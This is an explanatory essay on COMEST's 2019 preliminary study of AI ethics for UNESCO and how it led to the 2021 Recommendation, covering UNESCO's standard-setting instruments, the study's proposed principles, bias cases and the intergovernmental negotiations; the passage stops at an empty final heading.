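# COMEST's 2019 case for a global UNESCO instrument on the ethics of AI

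## Why UNESCO asked COMEST to study AI in 2018

A group of experts completed the Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 26 February 2019 for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The experts belonged to, or were helping, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, an advisory body known as COMEST after its French name. They argued that UNESCO should write global norms for artificial intelligence (AI) in a recommendation, a text that asks governments to adopt certain policies and report on what they have done. UNESCO's member states followed that advice and adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021.

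### How UNESCO sets norms for states

UNESCO had 193 member states when the study came out. Its *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a 1945 text that members have amended many times, tasks it with furthering peace and security through cooperation in education, science and culture. The constitution also bars UNESCO from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

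All member states meet in the General Conference, usually every two years, to decide policy and adopt international texts. Each state has one vote. The Conference elects 58 member states to the Executive Board, which prepares the Conference's agenda and oversees the work programme between sessions. The Director-General heads the Secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff, and may make proposals to both bodies but cannot vote in either.

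The General Conference can address norms to governments in three forms, which UNESCO calls standard-setting instruments. UNESCO's Constitution and the rules of procedure reproduced in its *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) govern two of them, conventions and recommendations. The majorities below are of the members present and voting.

| Instrument | Majority in the General Conference | Legal effect | What a member state must do afterwards |
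|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Two-thirds | Binds the states that ratify it | Submit it to the competent national authorities within a year; report on action taken |
| Recommendation | Simple | Its contents do not bind | Submit it to the competent national authorities within a year; report on action taken |
| Declaration | Simple, under the general voting rule | Its contents do not bind | Nothing under the Constitution, though the text may ask for some follow-up |

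Under the rules of procedure, a recommendation sets out principles and norms for regulating a question internationally and invites states to apply them through legislation or other steps. States may decline, but under UNESCO's Constitution every member state, including any that voted against the text, still has the duties to submit the text and to report to UNESCO.

Under the Constitution, a state can lose its vote in the General Conference if it falls too far behind on its dues, but there is no penalty for failing to submit a report. Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments*, a guide to UNESCO's texts on education, describes states as politically and morally obliged to carry out recommendations, even though these are not binding. The strength of that obligation depends largely on whether anyone examines the reports. In education, UNESCO's Committee on Conventions and Recommendations monitors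 what states do and hears complaints.

These procedures do not cover declarations. Both the rules of procedure and the Constitution's article on submitting texts to states mention only recommendations and conventions. At its twentieth session, in 1978, the General Conference passed a resolution allowing it to set different time limits for drafting any other kind of normative text, so a declaration can also be quicker to produce.

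UNESCO had mostly used declarations in its earlier work on the ethics of science. The best known is the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, which UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics* dates to 11 November 1997. It set out principles for genetic research and treatment and named human reproductive cloning as a practice contrary to human dignity. The UN General Assembly endorsed it the following year, so a declaration can evidently gain standing well beyond UNESCO. But governments had no duty under UNESCO's constitution to report what they had done about it.

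Twenty years later, in November 2017, the General Conference used both forms at one session, adopting a Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change and a Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers. The recommendation replaced a 1974 text and covers matters that governments handle through law and budgets, such as researchers' working conditions, their freedom to publish and the ethical oversight of their work. It also calls for states to report every four years. COMEST's experts thus had a recent example of each form when they came to consider AI.

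A recommendation takes longer to make than a declaration has to. Under the rules of procedure in UNESCO's 1996 manual, a proposal for a recommendation needs a preliminary study of its technical and legal aspects before it can go on the General Conference's provisional agenda, and the Executive Board must examine the proposal at least ninety days before the session opens. The Conference then decides by simple majority whether to regulate the question internationally and, if so, whether by convention or by recommendation. It may not vote on the finished text until its next ordinary session. The Director-General must send states a preliminary report at least fourteen months before that session, collect their comments, and send them a final report with a draft at least seven months before it. A special committee of technical and legal experts appointed by the states may then revise the draft.

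These intervals made the timing of any study important. The General Conference was due to meet in November 2019 and again in 2021. If a proposal on AI reached the Executive Board by the middle of 2019, states could hold the first vote that November and adopt a recommendation in 2021. If it missed that date, the first vote would be delayed until 2021 and adoption until 2023, unless two-thirds of the Conference agreed to suspend the rule.

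### COMEST and its report on robots

According to the encyclopedia entry *World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology*, UNESCO's General Conference acknowledged in the early 1990s that scientific and technical change raises questions that call for ethical reflection, and in 1997 it approved a commission, COMEST, to address them. The Executive Board adopted the commission's founding rules on 7 May 1998.

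Those rules, UNESCO's *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), provide for 18 members. The Director-General appoints them for four years, renewable once, after consulting academies of science and the national commissions that link each country to UNESCO. The members come from science, engineering, law, philosophy, culture, religion and politics, and they speak for themselves rather than for their governments. Member states may attend meetings only as observers. The commission's tasks include advising UNESCO on its ethics programme, advising decision-makers and detecting "the early signs of risk situations".

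After each session, COMEST reports to the Director-General, who passes the results to UNESCO's governing bodies. In *Ethical Advice across Scientific and Geographic Borders*, Sydnes writes that the commission's reports go to the General Conference and that its mandate is to give decision-makers criteria other than purely economic ones. The commission can therefore bring a subject to governments' attention, but it cannot make them act on it.

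By 2018 COMEST had already worked on subjects close to AI. In September 2017 it adopted a report on the ethics of robotics, which distinguished deterministic robots, whose programs fix their behaviour in advance, from cognitive robots, which learn from experience and so behave in ways their makers cannot fully predict. The distinction matters for responsibility because investigators can in principle trace harm caused by a deterministic machine to a fault by its designer, manufacturer or user, whereas the causes of harm by a learning machine are spread across many people and the machine's own training. The report proposed values and principles for robots, including human dignity, autonomy, privacy, responsibility and justice, and made recommendations for particular uses. Much of this applied equally to learning software that has no body. Late in 2017 the commission began to look at the internet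 of things, the network of everyday objects with sensors and connections. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a separate body, adopted a report on big data and health the same year.

### AI principles before 2019

Several groups had published ethical principles for AI by the end of 2018, and two international bodies were preparing theirs, so UNESCO was not early to the subject.

In January 2017, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles, ranging from research funding to the control of systems far more capable than people. The conference was held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards, released drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016 and December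 2017, chiefly for engineers and designers. In May 2018, the human rights organisations Amnesty International and Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration, which was based on existing human rights law and focused on discrimination by machine-learning systems. The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence followed in December 2018, after the Université de Montréal had consulted citizens and specialists for a year. Companies also wrote principles, including Google, which published its own in June 2018.

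None of these texts came from governments. Two others that would have official backing were still unfinished. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed in June 2018, published draft ethics guidelines for comment that December and a final version in April 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, convened an expert group in 2018 to prepare the principles that its members adopted in May 2019.

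UNESCO was an observer in the Commission's group and a member of the OECD's, according to its *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), the Spanish text of document 40 C/67, which went to the General Conference. The document also lists the Council of Europe, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization among the bodies producing reports and guidelines on AI.

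UNESCO justified adding to the many existing texts on AI ethics by pointing to its membership. In a notice for a session in Geneva on 10 April 2019, which appears in ITU's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), UNESCO wrote that "no global ethical framework or principles for AI developments and applications exist". This is accurate if "global" means that the world's governments had agreed to the text. Taken literally, it is hard to reconcile with the Asilomar or IEEE texts, whose drafters meant them for the whole world. UNESCO had an interest in the narrower reading, since few other organisations could produce a text with that kind of agreement.

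UNESCO developed the same argument in document 40 C/67. Nearly every country belongs to UNESCO, so it could bring rich and poor states, and different moral and cultural traditions, into one discussion. AI was also likely to change education, science, culture and communication, all of which fall within UNESCO's mandate. The document also argues that ethical work is needed because AI systems are not neutral and nobody can fully predict the decisions of intelligent machines. Bias enters these systems through their data and through people's choices in handling those data.

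The membership argument was weakened when the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, left UNESCO on 31 December 2018, after the study had begun but before it appeared. The country had given notice in 2017 for reasons unrelated to AI. A UNESCO text could still reach far more countries than an OECD one, but it would not formally apply to the United States while that country remained outside the organization.

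The main frameworks also left gaps in substance. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020) compared them a year after COMEST had finished, and still found too little on how to share AI's benefits fairly and how to assign responsibility. Fair sharing is a natural concern for UNESCO, where developing countries hold most of the votes.

### The request and the authors

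Interest in AI grew within UNESCO during 2018. According to document 40 C/67, a forum on AI and connected devices in cities met in Buenos Aires in May, and the delegations of Brazil and Turkey organised a seminar on AI in Paris in June. In August the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, asked COMEST for a preliminary study on the ethics of AI. The document says the study was meant to inform UNESCO's own reflection, and does not describe the request as an order for a legal instrument. This account comes from a paper that the Director-General submitted to the Executive Board in 2019, before the Board backed a recommendation. 40 C/67 reprints that paper as an annex.

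Meetings continued while the experts worked. The clearest demands came from a forum on AI in Africa in Benguérir, Morocco, in December 2018, where participants called for an AI strategy for the continent.

COMEST gave the work to an "extended working group" that included three outside experts, since its statutes let it call on specialists for particular subjects. Two COMEST members, Peter-Paul Verbeek and Marie-Hélène Parizeau, coordinated the group. Verbeek is a Dutch philosopher of technology. His university, the University of Twente, announced his appointment to the commission by the previous Director-General, Irina Bokova, in *Peter-Paul Verbeek in UNESCO Commission on Ethics*. Parizeau, a philosopher at Université Laval in Quebec, Canada, chaired COMEST at the time.

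The outside experts supplied knowledge of AI and its effects on rights. John Shawe-Taylor, a computer scientist at University College London, was known for his work on the mathematics of machine learning. Mark Latonero studied data and human rights at Data & Society, a research institute in the United States. Vidushi Marda, a lawyer from India, worked on AI for the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19.

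The other COMEST members who took part included the philosophers Tomislav Bracanović from Croatia, Luka Omladič from Slovenia and Sang Wook Yi from South Korea. Hagit Messer-Yaron, an electrical engineer from Israel, Amedeo Santosuosso, a legal scholar from Italy, Deborah Oughton, who works on environmental radioactivity in Norway, and Abdoulaye Sene, a sociologist from Senegal, also took part. Javier Juárez Mojica came from Mexico's telecommunications regulator. The British physicist John Finney joined through the Pugwash Conferences, a movement of scientists concerned with weapons and world affairs. COMEST's statutes invite the movement to participate in its work.

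Latonero and Messer-Yaron served in a personal capacity. Both are named on the study, although the United States and Israel had left UNESCO on the same day, eight weeks before it was published.

The study carries a disclaimer that it does not claim to be exhaustive and does not necessarily represent the views of UNESCO's member states. COMEST puts similar wording on its other reports, but the disclaimer mattered in practice here because the group had about six months to cover a subject that touches most of UNESCO's fields, and no government had yet agreed to any of its conclusions.

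## What the 2019 study argued and the principles it proposed

COMEST's group wrote a study of 108 numbered paragraphs, which UNESCO reprinted in full in document 40 C/67. The group first explained what AI is and went through UNESCO's fields of work one by one. It turned to the choice of a standard-setting instrument only in paragraph 99.

### What the group meant by AI

The group noted that AI had no agreed definition and used the term loosely (paragraphs 2 and 11) for machines that can learn and that may imitate or even exceed human abilities such as perception, language, reasoning and creativity. It separated "theoretical" AI, which uses computer models to study minds, from "pragmatic" AI, which builds programs for tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence (12–14). The direct ethical concerns came from pragmatic AI, starting with the loss of traditional jobs. The group said these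 concerns had become pressing because computers were now powerful enough to learn from very large datasets, and a few big companies had almost unlimited computing capacity and data on billions of people (3).

The group mentioned existential risk only once, in paragraph 1, where it said that Stephen Hawking and others feared AI could threaten humanity's existence by taking control of many parts of daily life. It did not develop the point. This was a choice, since the group cited the Asilomar principles, which address systems far more capable than people. It probably did not pursue the subject because it started from UNESCO's fields, none of which leads naturally to existential risk.

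### The argument in seven steps

The case for a recommendation is spread over several chapters. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. AI differs from earlier technologies. Multinational companies lead its development, it has no fixed location, it carries bias from its data, and nobody can fully explain its results (18–21).
2. AI performs or assists with cognitive tasks, so it affects all of UNESCO's main fields (1, 22–23).
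3. Existing sets of AI principles differ widely. Their drafters define AI differently and have different aims, such as governance, public policy or the training of engineers (100–101).
4. UNESCO could use a declaration to bring these texts together around a few guiding principles, but states might then agree only on general, abstract and non-binding ones (101).
5. A declaration might also fail to become an international reference straight away, because it would compete with other frameworks while the technology and its uses were still changing (101).
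6. The political climate had begun to favour regulation. People distrusted large technology companies, and the European Union's rules on personal data could prompt similar efforts on AI internationally (102).
7. A recommendation would take more time and energy, but it could add specific proposals to states and a reporting mechanism. It would also complement the work of the OECD, whose approach the group saw as one of economic governance (102–104).

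The group made a good case for international action. Companies that operate across borders can easily escape a single country's rules, and UNESCO's Secretariat wrote in document 40 C/67 that lasting solutions are possible only at the global level. The case for UNESCO in particular is weaker, because AI affects not only all of UNESCO's fields but also medicine, employment and warfare, where other international bodies have more expertise.

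The argument against a declaration has a more serious gap. The group worried that states would settle for non-binding generalities, but a recommendation does not bind them either. That leaves policy detail and reporting as the differences between the two instruments. UNESCO's rules do not prevent states from putting detailed policies into a declaration, and the group did not explain why governments that would weaken a declaration would accept detail in a recommendation. It may have been relying on experience, since COMEST had initiated the 2017 declaration on climate change and helped revise the 2017 recommendation on scientific researchers (99). The duty to report on a recommendation is a firmer difference, because it applies whatever the text contains. The group wanted reporting to help states monitor and regulate AI, and it wanted states to have tools for reviewing their own policies regularly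 (104). Its case therefore depended heavily on reporting, which had not yet been tried on AI.

### The missing option of a convention

The group compared only a declaration and a recommendation. It did not consider a convention, the one form that would have resolved its complaint about non-binding principles. The Secretariat named a convention as a third possibility in its covering paper, but preferred a recommendation because a non-binding text would be more flexible and better suited to complex ethical questions. The group had treated the same lack of binding force as a weakness of declarations. The Secretariat also wrote that the reports cited in the study agreed on the need for a non-binding recommendation, but the group does not attribute that conclusion to them in its chapter on the instrument.

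There were practical reasons to leave out a convention, since it needs a larger majority and states with large AI industries had little incentive to ratify one. The idea was also uncommon. Five years later, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) still found that very few proposals for governing AI had discussed treaty models. They examined framework conventions, in which states typically agree on general commitments first and settle the details later. Such a treaty would have met much of the Secretariat's concern about flexibility.

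The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, later took this route. PACE, its parliamentary assembly, called for a binding instrument on AI, possibly a convention open to non-members. The Council's ministers adopted a framework convention on 17 May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. This shows that a treaty on AI was possible, at least among states with a shared human rights system, but not that UNESCO's much larger and more varied membership could have agreed on one in 2021.

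### Did existing principles really diverge?

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), three researchers at ETH Zurich, were surveying AI guidelines while the group was finishing its work. In *Artificial Intelligence*, they reported on 84 documents they had found by 23 April 2019 through web searches, lists of guidelines and references in the texts they collected. Companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. About 88% were published after 2016, which supports the group's remark about a recent surge.

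Two of the researchers coded the texts independently and sorted the results into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 of the 84), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, meaning the avoidance of harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The documents differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Transparency, for instance, could mean that developers should disclose source code, their use of data, the limits of a system or its possible effects.

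The group was therefore right about implementation but overstated the differences between the principles themselves. However, Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, disclosure and communication all as transparency, and such broad categories make agreement look greater. Their 84 documents are also not fully independent, because they include three reports by the AI Now Institute, two versions of the IEEE's guidelines and COMEST's own robotics report.

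The survey still supports the group's conclusion, arguably better than the group's own premise did. If most drafters already agreed on the headings, another declaration listing them would have added little. Guidance on putting them into practice was still scarce, and Jobin and colleagues wrote that the next step must be to move from formulating principles to applying them.

They also found no guidelines issued separately by an African or South American country, while the United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34 of the 84. This supports UNESCO's argument that its wide membership could bring in countries the debate had missed. But the method may explain part of the gap, because the researchers included only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, which excluded anything available only in Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Chinese.

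The COMEST group's picture of the OECD was less convincing. The OECD passage it quoted covers labour markets and skills, but also privacy, safety and accountability for AI decisions. Gasparotti (2019), in *Les lignes directrices en matière d’éthique dans le domaine de l’intelligence artificielle*, compared the final OECD principles with the European Union's guidelines and found no significant difference between them. Gasparotti also noted that the leaders of the G20 economies had adopted the OECD text. The COMEST group had doubted that a UNESCO declaration would quickly become a reference, but the competing OECD principles became one within months of the study.

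### Twelve principles and eight concerns

In paragraph 107, the group proposed twelve general principles for a future recommendation. The table pairs each with the closest category in the survey by Jobin and colleagues.

| Principle | What the group asked for | Closest category in the survey (documents out of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI that complies with international human rights standards | None |
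| Inclusiveness | AI that avoids bias, allows for diversity and prevents a new digital divide | Justice and fairness (68) |
| Flourishing | AI that improves the quality of life | Beneficence (41) |
| Autonomy | Human control at all times | Freedom and autonomy (34) |
| Explainability | AI that can give some insight into how it works | Transparency (73) |
| Transparency | Openness about the data used to train AI | Transparency (73) |
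| Awareness and literacy | Citizens who know about algorithms and understand the basics of AI | None |
| Responsibility | Developers and companies that take ethics into account | Responsibility (60) |
| Accountability | Ways to attribute responsibility for AI-driven decisions and system behaviour | Responsibility (60) |
| Democracy | AI developed and used in line with democratic principles | None |
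| Good governance | Regular government reports on AI in policing, intelligence and security | None |
| Sustainability | Benefits weighed against the environmental impact of producing AI and its equipment | Sustainability (14) |

Privacy and non-maleficence, two of the five most common principles in the survey, are missing from the group's list. Privacy is a human right, so the first principle covers it by implication, but COMEST had named it separately in its report on robots. The absence of safety is harder to explain, because the Secretariat listed security and harmful uses of AI among the main challenges.

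The COMEST group went further than most in asking governments to report on their own use of AI in policing and intelligence. This would have required states to disclose activities they usually keep secret. Most of the other principles apply to developers or to the technology, and few are specific enough to check.

UNESCO's Secretariat observed in *Toward a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics* (2020), a working paper for the experts who drafted the recommendation, that COMEST had departed somewhat from the common use of "responsibility". The word normally concerns who caused an outcome or who must bear its consequences. Under COMEST's definition, a company could meet the principle by considering ethics while it developed a system, even if the system later did harm.

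Paragraph 108 adds eight concerns, one for each of UNESCO's fields and priorities. In education, the group wanted people to learn AI skills, critical thinking and how to cope with a changing labour market, and engineers to study ethics. In science, it called for human evaluation and control when researchers and decision-makers use AI, and warned against worsening structural inequalities. In culture, it asked for diversity and support for many languages. In communication, it asked for free expression, good journalism, access to information and limits on disinformation.

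The other four concerns apply across these fields. The group suggested using AI to study the causes of conflict, provided that AI always stays under human control. It said African countries should include AI in their development strategies, based on their own cultures, values and knowledge. It also said developers should keep gender bias out of algorithms and training data, and users should keep it out of decisions. On the environment, the group repeated its sustainability principle and added that AI could help monitor nature and prevent environmental crises. The parts on languages, journalism and African development best support the claim that UNESCO would add something to the OECD's work.

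### Two cases behind the principles

The group rarely traced a principle back to particular evidence, but two of its examples show how it could have done so.

The first comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where officials used a statistical tool to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect (52). Staff who took the calls saw a risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator. Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist whose book and article the group listed in its references, had criticised the tool for drawing on records of public services. The county had far more data on families that depended on public help than on those that paid for private care. Past use of public services could raise a family's score and make poor families look more dangerous to their children than richer ones with similar problems.

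This example supports the inclusiveness principle and the warning about structural inequalities. It also shows why the group asked for openness about training data, since critics cannot find the flaw without knowing which records went into the score. It does not show whether families fared worse with the tool than when staff relied on judgement alone, which would require comparing decisions made with and without the score.

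The second example, from the group's chapter on gender, is Amazon's hiring tool (90–91). Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team at the company had been building programs since 2014 to review job applications. The experimental tool rated candidates from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way, according to Arab News, which carried the story. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, explained that a program that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce, and that few of Amazon's engineers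 had presumably attended women's colleges.

The group's main remedy was better data (91). Amazon's experience suggests that this is not enough. Its engineers made the programs neutral to the offending terms, but Dastin's sources said, in a passage quoted by Super Punch, that this did not guarantee the programs would not discriminate in other ways. The tool also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". An employer would have to test the results for men and women separately, and be ready to abandon the tool. The group's concern about gender in paragraph 108 extends to the use of AI in decisions, but the group proposed no such test. Bias was also not the tool's only problem, since its results were close to random when Amazon shut it down.

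Both examples come from the United States, which had left UNESCO by then and so would have had no duty to report under a recommendation.

### Human control and explainability

The autonomy principle requires people to keep control of AI at all times. Earlier in the study, however, the group doubted that a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves what a system proposes, is sufficient (51, 53). It warned that organisations that use AI for its speed and its capacity to sort large amounts of data may have to give up their influence over the decision. In Allegheny County, staff always had the final say, but a worker with little time may simply follow an official-looking score. The county could therefore have formally satisfied the principle without anyone exercising much control.

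The principle could mean that a person must be able to understand and change every decision. That would rule out many systems that act faster than anyone can follow, such as those that block fraudulent payments. It could also mean only that someone can switch a system off or reverse its decisions afterwards, which is easier to achieve but protects people less. The group did not choose between these readings. UNESCO's working paper of 2020 conceded that constant control may not be possible in some situations, and concluded that the drafters would have to set conditions for human control and settle who bears the consequences.

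The fifth principle, which requires AI to be explainable, raises a similar problem because the group acknowledged in paragraph 21(e) that AI systems cannot be fully explained. The two statements are compatible if a partial explanation is enough, and the principle's wording suggests that it is, since it requires only some insight into how a system works. It is harder to decide how much insight is enough. A listener may need very little explanation of a music recommendation, while parents under investigation need to know which facts counted against them and how to dispute them. The group did not set different standards for such cases. A single strict standard would have excluded many of the neural networks that the group had described as central to recent progress, while a loose one would have given the parents almost no useful information.

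## From the study to the 2021 Recommendation

UNESCO's rules required a technical and legal paper before drafting could begin, so the Secretariat wrote one, numbered 206 EX/42, and attached COMEST's study to it. The Executive Board discussed both in spring 2019.

### The Secretariat's reasons and the Board's conditions

UNESCO's Secretariat and COMEST's group both favoured a recommendation, but for partly different reasons. The group wanted to help states intervene in a field that large companies dominate, while the Secretariat stressed AI's cross-border reach and the flexibility of a non-binding text. The group did not want another declaration because so many AI principles had appeared in 2018, but the Secretariat thought those principles made a global instrument timely.

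Many Board members gave reasons closer to COMEST's. They expected a recommendation to influence policy and to strengthen states' capacity to act in education, science, culture and communication. But COMEST's group had wanted the reporting mechanism to help states monitor and regulate AI, while these members valued it for building skills, sharing knowledge and identifying good practice. States can do all of that without anyone judging their conduct, so the Board was already weakening the part of the proposal that COMEST's case depended on most.

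The Board also set conditions. It wanted UNESCO to avoid duplicating the work of other bodies, especially within the United Nations, and asked the Director-General to report on that work at its next session. It wanted enough face-to-face talks between governments at UNESCO's headquarters, with African countries and experts from developing countries taking part. In response to developing countries' fear of falling further behind, it called for technology transfer, training and access to data. Many members wanted UNESCO to use its regular budget, although the Secretariat had suggested paying part of the cost from voluntary contributions.

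The General Conference agreed in November 2019, deciding in resolution 40 C/37 that a recommendation on the ethics of AI was "timely and relevant" and inviting the Director-General to submit a draft in 2021.

### The alternative of a new international body

A more radical answer to the Board's worry about duplication was to put one organisation in charge. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed an international agency that would help to create uniform standards for AI and advise policymakers. In an earlier version of the paper, they suggested calling it the International Artificial Intelligence Organization.

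Like the Secretariat, they started from the premise that the effects of AI cross borders, that national rules conflict, and that governments have little ability or desire to control what their rules do abroad. They concluded that states need a lasting institution, because writing rules is only a small part of regulation, which also involves detecting problems, supervising, and enforcing and revising the rules.

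Erdélyi and Goldsmith used a definition by the scholars Abbott and Snidal, who call law "hard" when it is precise, binding and backed by a third party with authority to interpret and apply it. A UNESCO recommendation can be precise, but it is not binding and has no such third party behind it. The recommendation COMEST wanted would therefore be more precise than a declaration and involve some reporting, but it would not create a regulator.

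A permanent agency could revise its standards as the technology changed, which is harder with a text that needs a vote of the General Conference. But governments would first have to agree on the agency's powers and pay for it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith accepted that a new body was not necessarily the best option. They named UNESCO's work on AI, the OECD's AI observatory and the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative of France and Canada, among the efforts that could take on the role or lead a debate about it.

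### Drafting and consultation in 2020

In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They had been due to meet for five days in April, but the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to work online. They took about six weeks to produce UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May.

UNESCO then consulted widely. Its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which the experts completed on 7 September, reports more than 800 responses to an online survey, more than 500 participants in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops. The consultation produced over 50,000 comments. According to UNESCO (2020), the process involved experts from 155 countries as well as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The experts drafting the text had only from August to early September to revise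 it, with more than 2,000 comments for each of them. Even with help from UNESCO's staff, they can hardly have considered every comment individually.

Some comments seem to have had an effect. The May version had no general rule for conflicts between principles, and the United Nations System (2020) asked the experts to explain how to handle them, for example when developers need larger datasets to reduce bias but collecting them harms privacy. UNESCO itself led the UN bodies that drafted these comments, according to UNSCEB's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on the Ethics*. In September the experts added a paragraph saying that trade-offs were inevitable and that the choice depended on context. The final text is stricter and requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

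### How governments negotiated the text

The September draft went to member states, and 48 of them sent written comments by the end of the year. Representatives of 102 states then met online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). The United States attended as an observer. UNESCO needed voluntary funding for the sessions, and the Netherlands, Kuwait and Japan contributed.

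About half of UNESCO's members took part in the sessions, and a quarter commented in writing. That is far more countries than the OECD could have gathered from its own members, but it falls short of the near-universal discussion UNESCO had promised. All members could still vote on the result in November.

The April session covered only a small part of the text. The chairperson, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, asked states to propose only substantive amendments, and they agreed to hold informal talks between the two sessions. In these talks, 130 experts from 70 countries worked through more than 300 amendments over twelve days. The experts could not make decisions, but in June the full meeting approved most of the paragraphs they had prepared.

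In *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, Natorski (2024) studied how states that disagreed so much could reach a common text. Natorski used the states' written positions and recordings of the deliberations, and drew on the French sociologist Luc Boltanski's work on how people justify themselves in disputes. The states' preferences ranged from liberal (broadly, putting individual rights first) to "sovereignist" (broadly, putting the authority of the state first). Natorski calls the agreement fragile and attributes it to two kinds of compromise. One is "structural normative hybridity", in which the text combines different sets of norms. The other is "situated normative ambiguity", in which the wording of a disputed passage allows more than one reading.

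The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, recorded disputes that fit this account. One paragraph, a clear case of a hybrid text, asks for respect for local customs and religious traditions but gives precedence to human rights. Iran and Russia wanted to delete the wording that gives human rights precedence, and Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and traditions, but the meeting kept both.

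The list of grounds for non-discrimination, for example, is ambiguous. The September draft named sexual orientation and gender identity, but the final list omits them and ends with "any other grounds", so a government can read them as included or not. Geingos did not record who objected to the earlier list.

States also argued over which claims to call rights. The September draft included a right to know when a decision is based on an algorithm. Some states wanted to recognise only the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the final text instead says that people "should be fully informed". Privacy remained a right, although the United Kingdom and Singapore preferred the Universal Declaration's wording, which protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy.

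Other compromises were closer to a trade. Russia asked for a statement that states would apply the text "on a voluntary basis". The other states accepted this, then resisted weakening the passage on businesses, partly because the text was now explicitly voluntary. Iran wanted a reference to unilateral coercive measures, a term for sanctions, which it said hinder cooperation on AI. Most states rejected this as outside UNESCO's mandate but added references to multilateralism and to the 1986 UN Declaration on the Right to Development.

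The dispute that mattered most for COMEST's case was over monitoring. Russia said the draft put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job. Many states disagreed and kept the section, but the text now offers UNESCO's help with assessments only to "interested" states. States still have a duty to report under UNESCO's constitution, though Russia's objection showed that at least one large state would resist close scrutiny.

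The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, on the schedule that the Secretariat had proposed before the pandemic.

### From twelve principles to ten

The published edition of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. It defines values as ideals that inspire behaviour, and principles as more concrete versions of those values that states can turn into policy. It credits COMEST's study for its treatment of education, science, culture and communication. The table shows what became of the study's twelve principles.

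| Principle in the 2019 study | What happened to it by 2021 |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Moved to the values, together with human dignity |
| Inclusiveness | Split between a value on diversity and a principle on fairness |
| Flourishing | Lost its heading; the value on human rights covers quality of life |
| Autonomy | Became "human oversight and determination" |
| Explainability and transparency | Merged into one principle |
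| Awareness and literacy | Kept |
| Responsibility and accountability | Merged into one principle |
| Democracy | Lost its heading; other principles mention it briefly |
| Good governance | Became a principle on involving many groups and adapting to change |
| Sustainability | Kept, with a separate value on the environment |

The three new principles are proportionality, safety and security, and privacy. They fill the two clearest gaps in COMEST's list, privacy and the avoidance of harm. Proportionality means that an AI system should do no more than a legitimate aim requires, and that its users should be able to justify choosing to use AI at all.

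The experts had made all three additions by May 2020. By September they had also settled on the four values and ten principles, and governments kept that structure but rewrote much of the text within it. The May version had called for continuous research into the safety of "long-term AI" to avoid catastrophic harms, but the experts dropped that sentence from the safety principle in September. Like COMEST's group, they concentrated on nearer-term problems.

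None of COMEST's principles closely matches the Recommendation's value of living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. When the United Kingdom asked where the description of human interconnection in that value came from, UNESCO's rapporteur recorded that the source was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become fully human through other people. This is some evidence that a UNESCO text could draw on ideas that guidelines from Europe and North America had mostly left out.

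Some of the merged principles are also better than the originals. COMEST's principle of responsibility only required companies to take ethics into account. The final text says that responsibility and liability for decisions based on AI should always fall on people or organisations, according to their role. It also says that a decision should come with a meaningful explanation when an AI system affects someone in a way that is not temporary, easily reversible or low-risk. People whose rights are affected should be able to ask a member of staff to review and correct the decision. Parents facing an investigation would gain more from these provisions than from COMEST's request for some insight into how AI works.

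The main COMEST demand missing from the ten principles is that governments report regularly on their use of AI in policing, intelligence and security. The final text goes further than COMEST's list in one respect, since it rejects outright the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. But outsiders cannot easily check whether a government complies if it does not have to disclose what its police and intelligence services are doing.

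### The wording on human control

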